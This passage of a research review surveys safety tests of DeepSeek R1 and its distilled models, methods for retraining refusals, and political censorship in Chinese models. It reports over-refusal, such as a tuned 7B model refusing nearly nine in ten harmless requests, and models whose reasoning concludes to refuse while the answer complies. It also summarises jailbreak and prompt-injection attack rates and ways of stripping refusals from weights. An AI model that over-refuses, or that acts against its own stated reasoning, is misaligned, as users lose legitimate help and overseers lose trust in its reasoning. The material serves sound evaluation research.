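| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | yes | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| R1 itself | V3-Base | no | 84.7% | 62.8% |

Every distilled model did far worse than R1 on plain requests. This is consistent with the missing safety stage, although R1 is also much larger. The 70B model did best of the six, but it is the largest and the only one whose starting model already refused harmful requests, so the table can't show which of these helped. The smaller Qwen models gave safe responses to jailbreaks more often than to plain requests, perhaps because they sometimes failed to follow the disguised request.

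### The 70B model against Llama 3.3

The 70B model and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct are the only before-and-after pair that shows how distillation changed existing refusals. Zhou and colleagues ran both models through their English-language tests. Lower scores in the table are better.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | 70B distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, unsafe responses | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks, unsafe responses | 72.9% | 77.7% |
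| Misuse of a tool that runs code, unsafe responses | 29.6% | 56.8% |
| Prompt injection, attack success rate | 25.1% | 39.0% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks, attack success rate | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, fully or in part | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Distillation nearly doubled the unsafe rate for the code tool. The difference on cyberattacks is small enough to be chance, but the one on AIR-Bench is not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the distilled model did worse in all their safety tests, but it did 7.5 points better on their jailbreak test, a difference also too large to be chance. Within AIR-Bench, it did 11 points better on hate and toxicity.

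Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on reasoning accidentally weakened Llama's refusals. Jiang and colleagues' comparison supports this. GPT-4o judged 350 pairs of answers and rated Llama 3.3's safer in 45.7 per cent and the distilled model's safer in 32.3 per cent. Against the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, however, the distilled model was rated safer 76.6 per cent of the time, so it probably kept much of its original tendency to refuse.

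### Six pairs of models in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six distilled models for the telecom operator China Unicom. Their benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, has the same five groups and 31 categories as the Chinese safety standard. One part consists of multiple-choice questions about identifying risky content, which the study scores by accuracy (ACC). The other part puts risky questions to the model and uses three measures:

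- RR-1, the rejection rate: how often the model refuses
- RR-2, the responsibility rate: how often it also gives the user constructive guidance
- HR, the harm rate: how often the answer is harmful

The table gives averages over six models. Its last column shows the distilled models after the team's own safety training.

| | Instruct models | Distilled models | Distilled, after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
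| ACC | 76.17% | 74.00% | 83.12% |
| RR-1 | 60.65% | 59.36% | 66.92% |
| RR-2 | 55.58% | 50.65% | 65.88% |
| HR | 5.58% | 3.13% | 1.55% |

On average, the distilled models were 2.17 points less accurate at identifying risky content and refused slightly less often, but they gave fewer harmful answers. Accuracy fell by 9.76 points for the 14B model but rose by 7.27 points for the 8B Llama model, which the team attributes to the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data. All six distilled models did worse on discrimination, where the 7B model's accuracy was 36.09 per cent, compared with 61.52 per cent for its Instruct counterpart.

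The team attributes these figures to distillation, but it used Instruct versions as the "before" models throughout. According to DeepSeek's list, only the 70B model started from an Instruct version. The other five comparisons are between one company's chat-trained model and DeepSeek's distilled model, both built from the same pretrained model. These comparisons can't show what distillation removed, though they can help someone choose between the two models.

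In the valid 70B pair, accuracy fell from 87.43 to 82.58 per cent, while refusals rose from 52.48 to 55.08 per cent and harmful answers fell from 6.91 to 3.46 per cent. These results are nearly the reverse of Zhou and colleagues' English results. Llama's pretraining data contained little Chinese, so the Chinese examples may have taught it to refuse in a language in which it had been poor at refusing.

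The 32B pair's harm rates also varied widely between tests. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no harmful answers and the distilled model's harm rate was 0.86 per cent. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, put 1,000 English questions to the same two models and found harm rates of 16.7 and 50.7 per cent respectively.

### From 2 per cent to 53 per cent

Results differ most for the 8B Llama version. *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek* (Xu, Gardiner and Belguith, 2025) reports a baseline attack success rate of 2 per cent on 100 harmful prompts, after a manual review removed answers in which the model had misunderstood the question. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply an unsafe rate of 53.4 per cent on StrongReject. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) reports 46 per cent on 50 plain requests from AdvBench.

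Chance can't explain the gap, because a model with 2 failures in 100 is very unlikely to have a true rate above about 7 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the reasoning trace. When Jiang and colleagues scored traces and answers separately for the whole R1 family, 22.4 per cent of the StrongReject responses had a safe answer after an unsafe trace. Scoring only the answers would count all of these as safe. If the 8B model had the same share, scoring only its answers would lower its unsafe rate from 53 to about 31 per cent, still far above 2.

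The studies also use different judges. Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2 per cent of responses in Jiang and colleagues' check, and a classifier may flag an answer that a person would accept because it includes clear warnings. The prompts come from different collections, and discarding misunderstood questions changes the total.

The test set-up affects scores even on mathematics. The 8B model scored 89.1 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark in DeepSeek's own test and 63.8 per cent in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' test. Nobody has run the same prompts through all these procedures, so the size of each effect is unknown. But two separate teams found rates near 50 per cent, and 2 per cent probably understates the rate for anyone who reads the whole output.

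### Training refusals in afterwards

Because the weights are public, others can add the safety training that DeepSeek left out. The China Unicom team did this for R1 and the six distilled models, using about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with worked reasoning so that the models would not lose their ability to reason.

Across the seven models, accuracy in identifying risky content rose from 73.63 to 84.35 per cent, with the largest gain for R1 (20.29 points). The harm rate fell from 2.78 to 1.33 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the gain in the rejection rate as 18.39 points, but its results table shows a rise from 60.54 to 68.93 per cent, or 8.39 points. The larger figure is probably a typing error.

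The reasoning scores changed little. The models lost between 0.3 and 4.1 points in coding and at most 3.1 in mathematics. But the team did not test harmless questions, so some of the extra refusals could be over-refusals. The refusal questions cover the same 17 risks as the must-refuse bank in the Chinese standard, where the pass mark is 95 per cent. The tuned models' 68.93 per cent would clearly fail if the standard required a model to refuse all of these questions, but it may not.

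Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, used R1 to write training data for the models distilled from it. They had noticed that R1 often mentions a risk in its reasoning trace and then complies, so they instructed it to refuse clearly whenever it found an obvious risk. They kept only the refusals, 10,000 to plain harmful requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks, and trained five of the distilled models on them.

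In the table, the harm score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. PAIR is an automated attack that rewrites a prompt after each failure. Each cell gives the figures before and after the training.

| Distilled model | Harm score, plain | Harm score, PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4% → 88.8% |
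| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8% → 18.8% |

The harm scores improved greatly, but after training the 7B model refused nearly nine in ten harmless requests. The team calls this "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", which seems an understatement even for the 32B model, whose refusals nearly quadrupled. This is probably because every training prompt was harmful, so the model had no examples of requests it should answer.

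### Five risky reasoning patterns

Zhang, Loye and colleagues asked why copying R1's safe responses often doesn't make a smaller model safe. They took harmful questions wrapped in jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses and used a classifier, ReasoningShield, to keep only the safe ones. After training on 1,000 of these plus 100 harmless examples, the 7B model still failed against PAIR 54 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent before. The researchers then used OpenAI's o3 to look for five patterns in the traces:

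- Lack of safety awareness: the trace never identifies the request as harmful.
- Strong vacillation: the trace weighs whether to fulfil the harmful request itself.
- Weak vacillation: the trace rejects the harmful request but considers going along with the harmless-looking wrapping, such as a role the jailbreak assigns.
- Harmful additions: the trace adds details that would help the user do harm, such as the components of a poison.
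- Inconsistency between reasoning and answer: for example, the trace concludes that the model should refuse, and the answer complies.

ReasoningShield removed most of these but kept traces with weak vacillation, because nothing in them is harmful. Their share of the data rose from 33 to 66 per cent. In a test with 250 examples per group, removing the other four patterns brought no improvement, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45 to 21 per cent. A model trained on such traces seems to learn that it may comply with part of a jailbreak.

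Deleting every affected example would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data, so the researchers changed their instructions to R1. The improved instructions tell it to refuse immediately in both the trace and the answer, without looking for other ways to fulfil the request. The table compares the resulting training set with others, with results averaged over the 7B, 8B and 32B distilled models and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

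| Training data | PAIR success rate | Reasoning score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 64.8 | 2.0% |
| R1's safe responses, filtered | 63.0% | 64.0 | 1.9% |
| RealSafe instructions | 26.0% | 65.1 | 5.5% |
| Improved instructions | 13.0% | 62.7 | 7.5% |
| Short traces written by GPT-4o | 13.5% | 63.7 | 6.9% |
| Fixed checklist of harm categories | 7.0% | 64.1 | 9.4% |
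| Refusals with an empty trace | 38.5% | 56.0 | 4.8% |

The much-quoted fall from 63.0 to 13.0 per cent compares two training sets, and the models started at 76.0 per cent. Short traces and a fixed checklist worked about as well as long reasoning, which suggests that a model doesn't need much reasoning to refuse well. But leaving the trace empty badly harmed reasoning ability in some cases, with the 32B distilled model's mathematics score falling from 92.2 to 52.2.

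With the RealSafe instructions, the 7B model refused 5.3 per cent of harmless requests in this study, against 88.8 per cent in the original RealSafe test. The 100 harmless examples probably explain most of the difference, since over-refusal in this study reached 54.7 per cent without them. However, the examples came from XSTest, which also supplied the test questions, so the low rates may not hold for other harmless requests.

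### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues coined the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop from the original model's score:

tax = score before safety training − score after it, or zero if the score does not fall

Huang and colleagues trained the 32B distilled model on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed reasoning trace and a refusal, while SafeChain has long traces.

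| 32B distilled model | Harmful answers | Correct on GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.7% | 55.56% |
| After DirectRefusal | 6.3% | 40.40% |
| After SafeChain | 42.1% | 54.55% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but lowered its GPQA score by 15 points, or 30 of the 198 questions. That erased its reasoning advantage over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this benchmark. After SafeChain training, the model answered only two fewer questions correctly, but most of the harm remained. Jiang and colleagues had reported that their data improved safety and preserved performance on six reasoning benchmarks. This model's results roughly fit that report, but another 32B reasoning model lost 7.09 points on average after the same training.

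Later results cast doubt on the conclusion by Huang and colleagues that the trade-off seems unavoidable. Huang's team trained at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that worked best in tests by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, where higher rates damaged reasoning. The fixed trace in DirectRefusal probably did harm too, as empty traces did in those tests. Some loss may remain even with better methods. Four of the five RealSafe-R1 models lost about one to two points on average, excluding a truthfulness test on which the tuned models improved. The RealSafe-R1 team reports that average performance held steady or rose, but its average includes that test.

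The definition also leaves out over-refusal. By the average reported in RealSafe-R1, the 7B model had no safety tax, although it had become useless for many ordinary questions.

Safety training for a distilled model can take little compute and data. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal run on a 32B model took ten minutes on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. *STAR-1* (2025) uses only about 1,000 examples, a number Zhang, Loye and colleagues also found sufficient. Anyone running a distilled model can also skip training and force it to start with an empty reasoning trace. Jiang and colleagues found this the most effective of three such methods, but it gives up the reasoning these models are designed to do.

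### Safety data from the model itself

Most work from 2026 attributes the safety tax to training data that is unlike the model's own writing. Training a small model to imitate a larger model's traces changes its general style of reasoning as well as its refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) therefore has the model generate its own safety examples and filters them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites existing examples to be closer to what the model would produce.

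In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) train a model on responses it generates during training. A frozen copy of the same model, given safety instructions, supplies the target for each token. Compared with methods that use fixed or external examples, the trade-off between safety and reasoning improved most for small models, by 8.85 points for the 1.5B distilled model. Most of the change falls on the early tokens, where the model settles on complying or refusing, which would explain why the rest of its reasoning suffers less.

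*SAVeR$^2$* adds a reinforcement-learning stage, which DeepSeek had left to others. It fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, selects questions of moderate difficulty, and then trains with several verifiable rewards. This selection suits the kind of algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, because with that kind of algorithm a model learns nothing from questions it always or never answers safely.

### Republished models and later releases

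The RealSafe-R1 and China Unicom teams both published their tuned models, and anyone else can publish a version that refuses less often. A downloaded model with "DeepSeek-R1" in its name may therefore combine Alibaba's pretraining, DeepSeek's distillation and an unknown third party's fine-tuning. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which disclaims the authors' liability.

Under the Chinese rules, whoever offers such a model to the public as a service must assess it, but someone who only uploads the weights probably does not have to. In practice, the safety of a republished model depends on who last trained it and who runs it, so a deployer should test the exact files it plans to use.

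It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek and Alibaba now treat their smaller models differently. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety, but one of its three safest models is a Qwen reasoning model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. In Zhang, Loye and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B failed only 4 per cent of plain requests but 92 per cent under the PAIR jailbreak. Newer Qwen3.5 models, including one with 9 billion parameters, resisted known jailbreaks very well. Alibaba's training has evidently improved, though the scores can't show whether distillation played a part.

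Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, a small distilled model would almost certainly fall in the lowest tier. That tier still requires an ordinary safety assessment, which would be more than DeepSeek reported for its six distilled models of 2025.

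## Political refusals, measured in the weights and in the hosted services

Developers broadly agree that a model shouldn't help someone build a bomb, so testers can judge answers to such requests the same way for every model, but there is no such agreement on political subjects. A Chinese model asked about the 1989 Tiananmen protests may decline, give the official line or get the facts wrong, and the cause may be in the weights or on the provider's servers. Test results therefore depend heavily on the questions, the language of the prompt and whether researchers test a hosted service or a downloaded model.

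### Questions that separate politics from danger

The most cited comparison is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), published in PNAS Nexus. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and asked each question 100 times per model in separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia. The table gives the results for prompts in Chinese.

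| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | – |
| ChatGLM (now Z.ai's GLM) | 10% | 8% |
| Non-Chinese models | 0–2.8% | 6–10% |

Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese models and the others. The difference between the two groups mostly disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain it. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and anyone can now download them. A developer could have trained on them since, which could affect the results of newer tests that use the same set.

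A question about China can also be harmful for reasons unrelated to politics. In *R1dacted*, a study of DeepSeek's R1, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83 per cent of an existing collection of 1,156 sensitive prompts. Many of these prompts were harmful whichever country they concerned. The team therefore built its own set, mostly from Reddit and Twitter posts, and removed every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, it kept the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored.

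In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. To separate the effect of politics from that of danger, they set otherwise identical versions in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country.

| Requests refused, in English | China | Foreign democracy | Invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
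| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between identical requests. The Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) also refused 59.7 per cent of requests for help with organising people, compared with 32.6 per cent of requests for help with stating an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests that supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors leave much criticism online but remove posts that could mobilise people. The models are less selective, since they also refused 42 per cent of the requests that only criticised the government.

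*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes another way to isolate the effect of political content, which is to rewrite the prompt without it. If refusals then fall, the political content was causing them.

Small question sets can be very misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) first screened models with eight sensitive questions about China and eight matched questions about Western events. Kimi K2 refused the questions about China 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones. With 32 questions of each kind, the gap fell to 9 points. For a version of DeepSeek V3, it fell from 75 points to −3.

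### What counts as a refusal

Pan and Xu searched short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human readers more than 90 per cent of the time. A keyword search misses fluent answers that leave out the facts, so they also checked accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

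Newer models seem to reframe sensitive questions more often instead of refusing them. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to several generations of Qwen, and a Gemini model scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
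| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 each | 5.00 |

Counting refusals alone would make Qwen3.5 look uncensored. The scores are rough, because in another check a human reader agreed with Gemini on only 14 of the 43 answers it classed as evasive. But the shift fits other evidence. China Media Project (2026) exposed Qwen3's reasoning on a political question and found instructions to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested deflected in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, so an audit that counts only English refusals would miss most of this behaviour.

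CAISI's finding on DeepSeek also concerns content more than refusals. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The summary gives only the ratio, which could mean 4 per cent against 1 or 40 per cent against 10, and omits the number of questions and the judging method. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, so the app's filter did not cause the difference.

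Some of the slant comes from pretraining text that American developers also use. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that was 91 per cent accurate at telling sanitised Chinese text from other text, and found censorship bias in every model tested. A study in Nature, described in *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), found that state media in training data makes models rate a government more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight media control. Fortune (2026) notes that this research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. Because American developers also use this text, a test of Chinese models needs non-Chinese models for comparison.

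### What R1's weights withhold

Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored answers even when people ran it privately, so the behaviour is in the weights. In 97.3 per cent of the collected cases, R1 skipped its reasoning trace and gave a stock answer that praised China or restated the official position. The rest were plain refusals.

The team chose the 10,030 prompts because they were censored, so the set can't show how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. To measure that, the team had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored more than 90 per cent of the questions on each of 86 subjects, including all of the questions on 66 of them. The lowest rate, 67 per cent, was for the Great Leap Forward.

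The 10,030 prompts are more useful for comparing languages and models. GPT-4o translated them, and GPT-4.1 classified R1's answers to the translations.

| Model and language | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models, English | 0.15–0.30% |

R1's rate is lower in languages that DeepSeek did not use for R1's reinforcement learning. Question selection explains part of the gap between R1 and V3, since the set leaves out any question that only V3 would censor. But the gap is too large for selection to explain easily, and R1 started from a base model without V3's chat training, so DeepSeek must have added most of R1's political refusals while training R1.

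The distilled models offer evidence of when R1 learned to censor. They were trained on the examples from R1's third training stage, and in English they censored almost nothing. Yet models easily learn censorship from examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples, and a small Qwen model trained on the mixture censored 95.5 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. So the third-stage data probably contained few censored answers. This suggests that R1 learned to censor in the fourth stage, when DeepSeek used its safety reward model, or in training that the company did not describe. Undescribed training is quite plausible, because the stock wording and missing reasoning traces look more like the result of copying examples than of training with a reward.

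The distilled models are more censored in Chinese. Frank collected 32 answers in Chinese from the 7B model, and human readers found official framing in 78 per cent of them. The rate was 94 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the model DeepSeek started from, so much of the framing probably came from Alibaba.

### What the service adds

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They sent each service 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server to see answers that the service had sent but then removed from the screen. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service's filter blocked at least once.

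| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek (V3) | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (2.5 Max) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The filters acted on the question, on the results of a web search or on the answer. Blocks on the question almost always recurred in all five runs. Only 29 of the 349 blocks on the answer did, because the model words its answer differently each time. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a content warning, so the weights did not cause this block.

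DeepSeek's app mostly blocked answers (62 per cent of its blocks), and Qwen's mostly blocked questions (74 per cent). The blocked DeepSeek answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the model had usually almost finished answering. DeepSeek's app also blocked some questions before the model wrote anything, a step missing from DeepSeek's published description of its filter. The study counts only blocks imposed from outside the model, so a stock answer written by the model itself would be counted as unblocked.

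Sending the same prompt by two routes isolates the service's effect more directly. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". All 20 got answers when sent to the same vendor's model through an intermediary, NanoGPT. These were finance questions, so the filter was blocking ordinary business use. All three DeepSeek models in the study refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Such refusals were rare, with 18 remaining in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models after the Kimi questions were rerouted.

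For DeepSeek's R1, then, the weights alone withhold answers on nearly every sensitive subject. With V3 the service did much of the work.

### The October 2026 measurements of Qwen

Two companies published measurements of Qwen in late October 2026. Both release modified versions of the models they tested, so each had a commercial or reputational interest in finding a problem that its version fixes. This account follows the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

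Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and had another language model judge the answers. On the 113 questions counted as politically sensitive, the judge found 98 of the original model's answers censored (86.7 per cent), compared with 4 (3.5 per cent) for Interpretic's modified version. The gap is too large to be chance. However, Interpretic does not name the judge on the model page or say whether a person checked its verdicts. Frank found that an AI judge can classify an incomplete answer as evasive, so the true figure for the original may be lower. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

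The 86.7 per cent isn't comparable with the 36 per cent that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because their keyword search counted only refusals and their figure includes the less sensitive questions.

Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model, on a benchmark of 500 questions that Hirundo wrote itself. It judged 46.6 per cent of the answers to contain censorship, bias or propaganda, and 4.0 per cent after Hirundo modified the model. Hirundo also asked the model to write the same small web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client, and then attacked the finished programs with standard tools.

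| Client named in the prompt | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | 70% of programs exploitable | 59% for a Chinese defence contractor |
| US defence contractor, with security instructions in the prompt | 74% exploitable | 59% for a neutral client |
| Hong Kong pro-democracy group | nearly half let any user read everyone's private data | about a third for a neutral client |

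Hirundo's statistics suggest that none of these gaps is due to chance. But the company reported the programming task with the clearest gap out of 11, which makes a chance finding more likely. If no task had a real gap and Hirundo tested each at the usual 5 per cent level, at least one would still look significant about 43 per cent of the time.

Even if the gaps are real, they don't show sabotage, and Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone put them there on purpose. A model that associates certain clients with certain kinds of code could produce them by accident. After the modification, the three gaps were no longer significant, although the model still treated the US contractor differently from the neutral client in another comparison.

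The anoni.net community had found no independent replication of either study by 1 November, and no response from the Qwen team. Replication should take little effort, because both original models, both modified ones and Interpretic's questions are public. Earlier work agrees with these findings on censorship but not on code. SpeechMap, a public research project, found in May 2025 that Qwen3's weights censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English and only sometimes in Finnish. It also recorded many errors from the API of the commercial Qwen-Max, which it interpreted as an extra layer of filtering.

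### One mechanism or two

If political and harm refusals depend on the same thing inside a model, removing one should weaken the other. Researchers can test this with modified models.

The best known is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in 2025. Perplexity trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 censored topics. R1 1776 gave no censored answers to Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts, but the retraining may have made it less accurate. The team used a prompt to get around the original R1's censorship, then compared the two models' answers. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58 per cent of the comparisons. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989.

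R1 1776 doesn't settle the question, because the team had removed harmful requests from its prompts and did not test whether the model still refused them.

The strongest evidence that harm refusals can survive the removal of political refusals comes from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-Next-80B while it ran, without retraining it. Political refusals almost disappeared, but the model still refused the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and kept nearly all of its general ability. The company later published a modified version, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, which still refuses harmful instructions and jailbreaks, according to its model card. The model was a favourable case, since the Huawei study had ranked the original among its safest. The evidence for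 the modified version comes from the company that made it.

Frank searched several models for internal patterns that distinguish sensitive subjects from neutral ones and harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of five models, including Qwen3-8B and a distilled R1, the two patterns were almost unrelated. In an early GLM model they overlapped strongly for a narrow set of political questions but much less for a broader one. Suppressing the political pattern ended political refusals, and three of the four models tested this way then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. Qwen3-8B instead confused events, for instance replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Other researchers also found a distinct internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and tested it on 30 prompts (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026).

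Qwen3-8B also provides the main evidence for a link between harm refusals and political censorship. Frank reports that suppressing the model's harm pattern removed political censorship as well. But by the paper's own count, 35 per cent of the answers to political questions were still refusals after that change, across the strengths tested. A partial link would make sense if the model recognised politics and danger separately but used some of the same mechanisms to refuse both.

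R1's behaviour also suggests that it learned two separate habits. It usually discusses a harmful request in its trace before refusing, as Zhou and colleagues found, but on political questions it tends to skip the trace and give a stock answer. Both habits may still come from the same training stage, because the distilled models, which did not go through R1's fourth stage, mostly lack them.

On balance, the evidence favours separate mechanisms for political and harm refusals, though they share parts in some models. It is therefore possible to remove the political refusals and keep the harm refusals, but a particular modified model may not have kept them, so anyone who downloads one should test its harm refusals separately.

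### Do the content rules weaken or strengthen harm refusals?

Separate mechanisms could still compete for a developer's time and money. On one reading, the Chinese rules draw effort away from preventing harms such as biological weapons and malware, which they don't require developers to test for. R1 seems to fit this reading, since it censored nearly every sensitive subject, but most jailbreaks worked on it when its filter was absent.

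The weakness in this argument is that political refusals appear to need little training and to do little harm to a model's other abilities. Adding 30 answers about Taiwan left the small model's scores in mathematics and science largely unchanged. Staff time for annotation and assessment may cost more than the training, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it costs. Developers who don't answer to Chinese regulators have also released models with weak refusals, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts spreading harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied 61.7 per cent of the time, and every model from the French company Mistral complied more than 87 per cent of the time.

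The opposite reading is that developers built refusals only because the same rules forced them to. The standard covers terrorism and violence as well as subversion, and a company that has to build refusals for political content can use the same process for drugs or fraud with little extra work. Pan and Xu provide some evidence that the rules matter for politics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study from before August 2023, refused least, though they caution that its academic origins may explain this. DeepSeek's six distilled models also fit this reading. Releasing a model for download requires no filing, and these models came with few refusals of either kind, though that may be because DeepSeek saw them as a demonstration.

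But American companies trained refusals without any such law, and Chinese companies with foreign customers have commercial reasons to do the same. The rules may have prompted some companies to add refusals sooner, or to add them at all, without being the only cause.

Neither account fully explains the differences between developers. Qwen3.5-9B got the maximum score for official framing in Frank's test, but in tests by Deniz and colleagues it resisted known jailbreaks about as well as the best closed models. So heavy political training does not rule out strong refusals of harmful requests, at least at a company as large as Alibaba. Z.ai's GLM models have repeatedly been among the least politically restricted. In Quelle and colleagues' test, compliance was 55 to 78 points lower for factual claims critical of China than for harmless claims in every Chinese model except GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2's resistance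 to attack is mixed, so lighter political restrictions did not bring uniformly better safety.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure the balance directly, using 58 political and 58 non-political harmful requests matched for severity. The gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests. But with only eight models, shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" produced a difference at least that large 24 per cent of the time. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

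Three kinds of data would help to separate the readings:

- Tests of old and new weights from the same developer, on both political and harmful requests. If the rules forced companies to build refusals, both kinds should rise sharply after August 2023, and harm refusals should rise faster than in foreign open-weight models of the same age. If the rules diverted effort, political refusals should rise while harm refusals fall behind those foreign models.
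- Paired training runs from one base model. Each copy would get the same number of safety examples, with a different share of political ones. Worse refusals of malware requests as the political share grew would show a direct cost.
- Each company's count of annotations, test questions and reviewers for each of the 31 risks, before and after its first filing.

The old weights are still available for many models, and a university could afford the training runs on a small model. The staffing and annotation figures would have to come from the developers, who could publish them without revealing any test questions.
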